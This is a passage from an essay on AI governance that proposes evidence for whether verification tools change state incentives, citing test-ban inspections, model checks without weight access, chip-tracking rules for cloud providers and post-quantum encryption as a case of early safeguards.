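The best evidence that tools change incentives would be a government dropping a stated objection after engineers have resolved it. The United States provided a partial example when it reduced its demands for test-ban inspections during Project Vela. For AI, a more direct test would be China's reaction to a jointly tested method of checking models without seeing their weights. If governments responded to each solution with a new objection, that would support the Chatham House view.

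Stronger evidence for that view would be a binding agreement that came soon after a crisis and relied on tools that had existed for years. A crisis that hurt the United States and China equally, had a clear cause and still produced no rules would be evidence against it, as would an ambitious treaty signed without a recent crisis.

Researchers could test Winner's concern by following a tool after it is adopted, counting how many small companies leave the market and checking whether agencies use the data for purposes outside the agreement. Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign cloud providers is an early opportunity to do this, since small and large providers will have to meet the same rule.

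Quantum computing may be the clearest test of whether inventing a safeguard before the threat arrives makes a difference. Sandberg expects mature quantum computers to break nearly all current encryption, and researchers are already developing replacements that can resist them. The early start will have prevented the harm if banks and governments switch in time, but it will have made little difference if they delay until someone reads their secrets.
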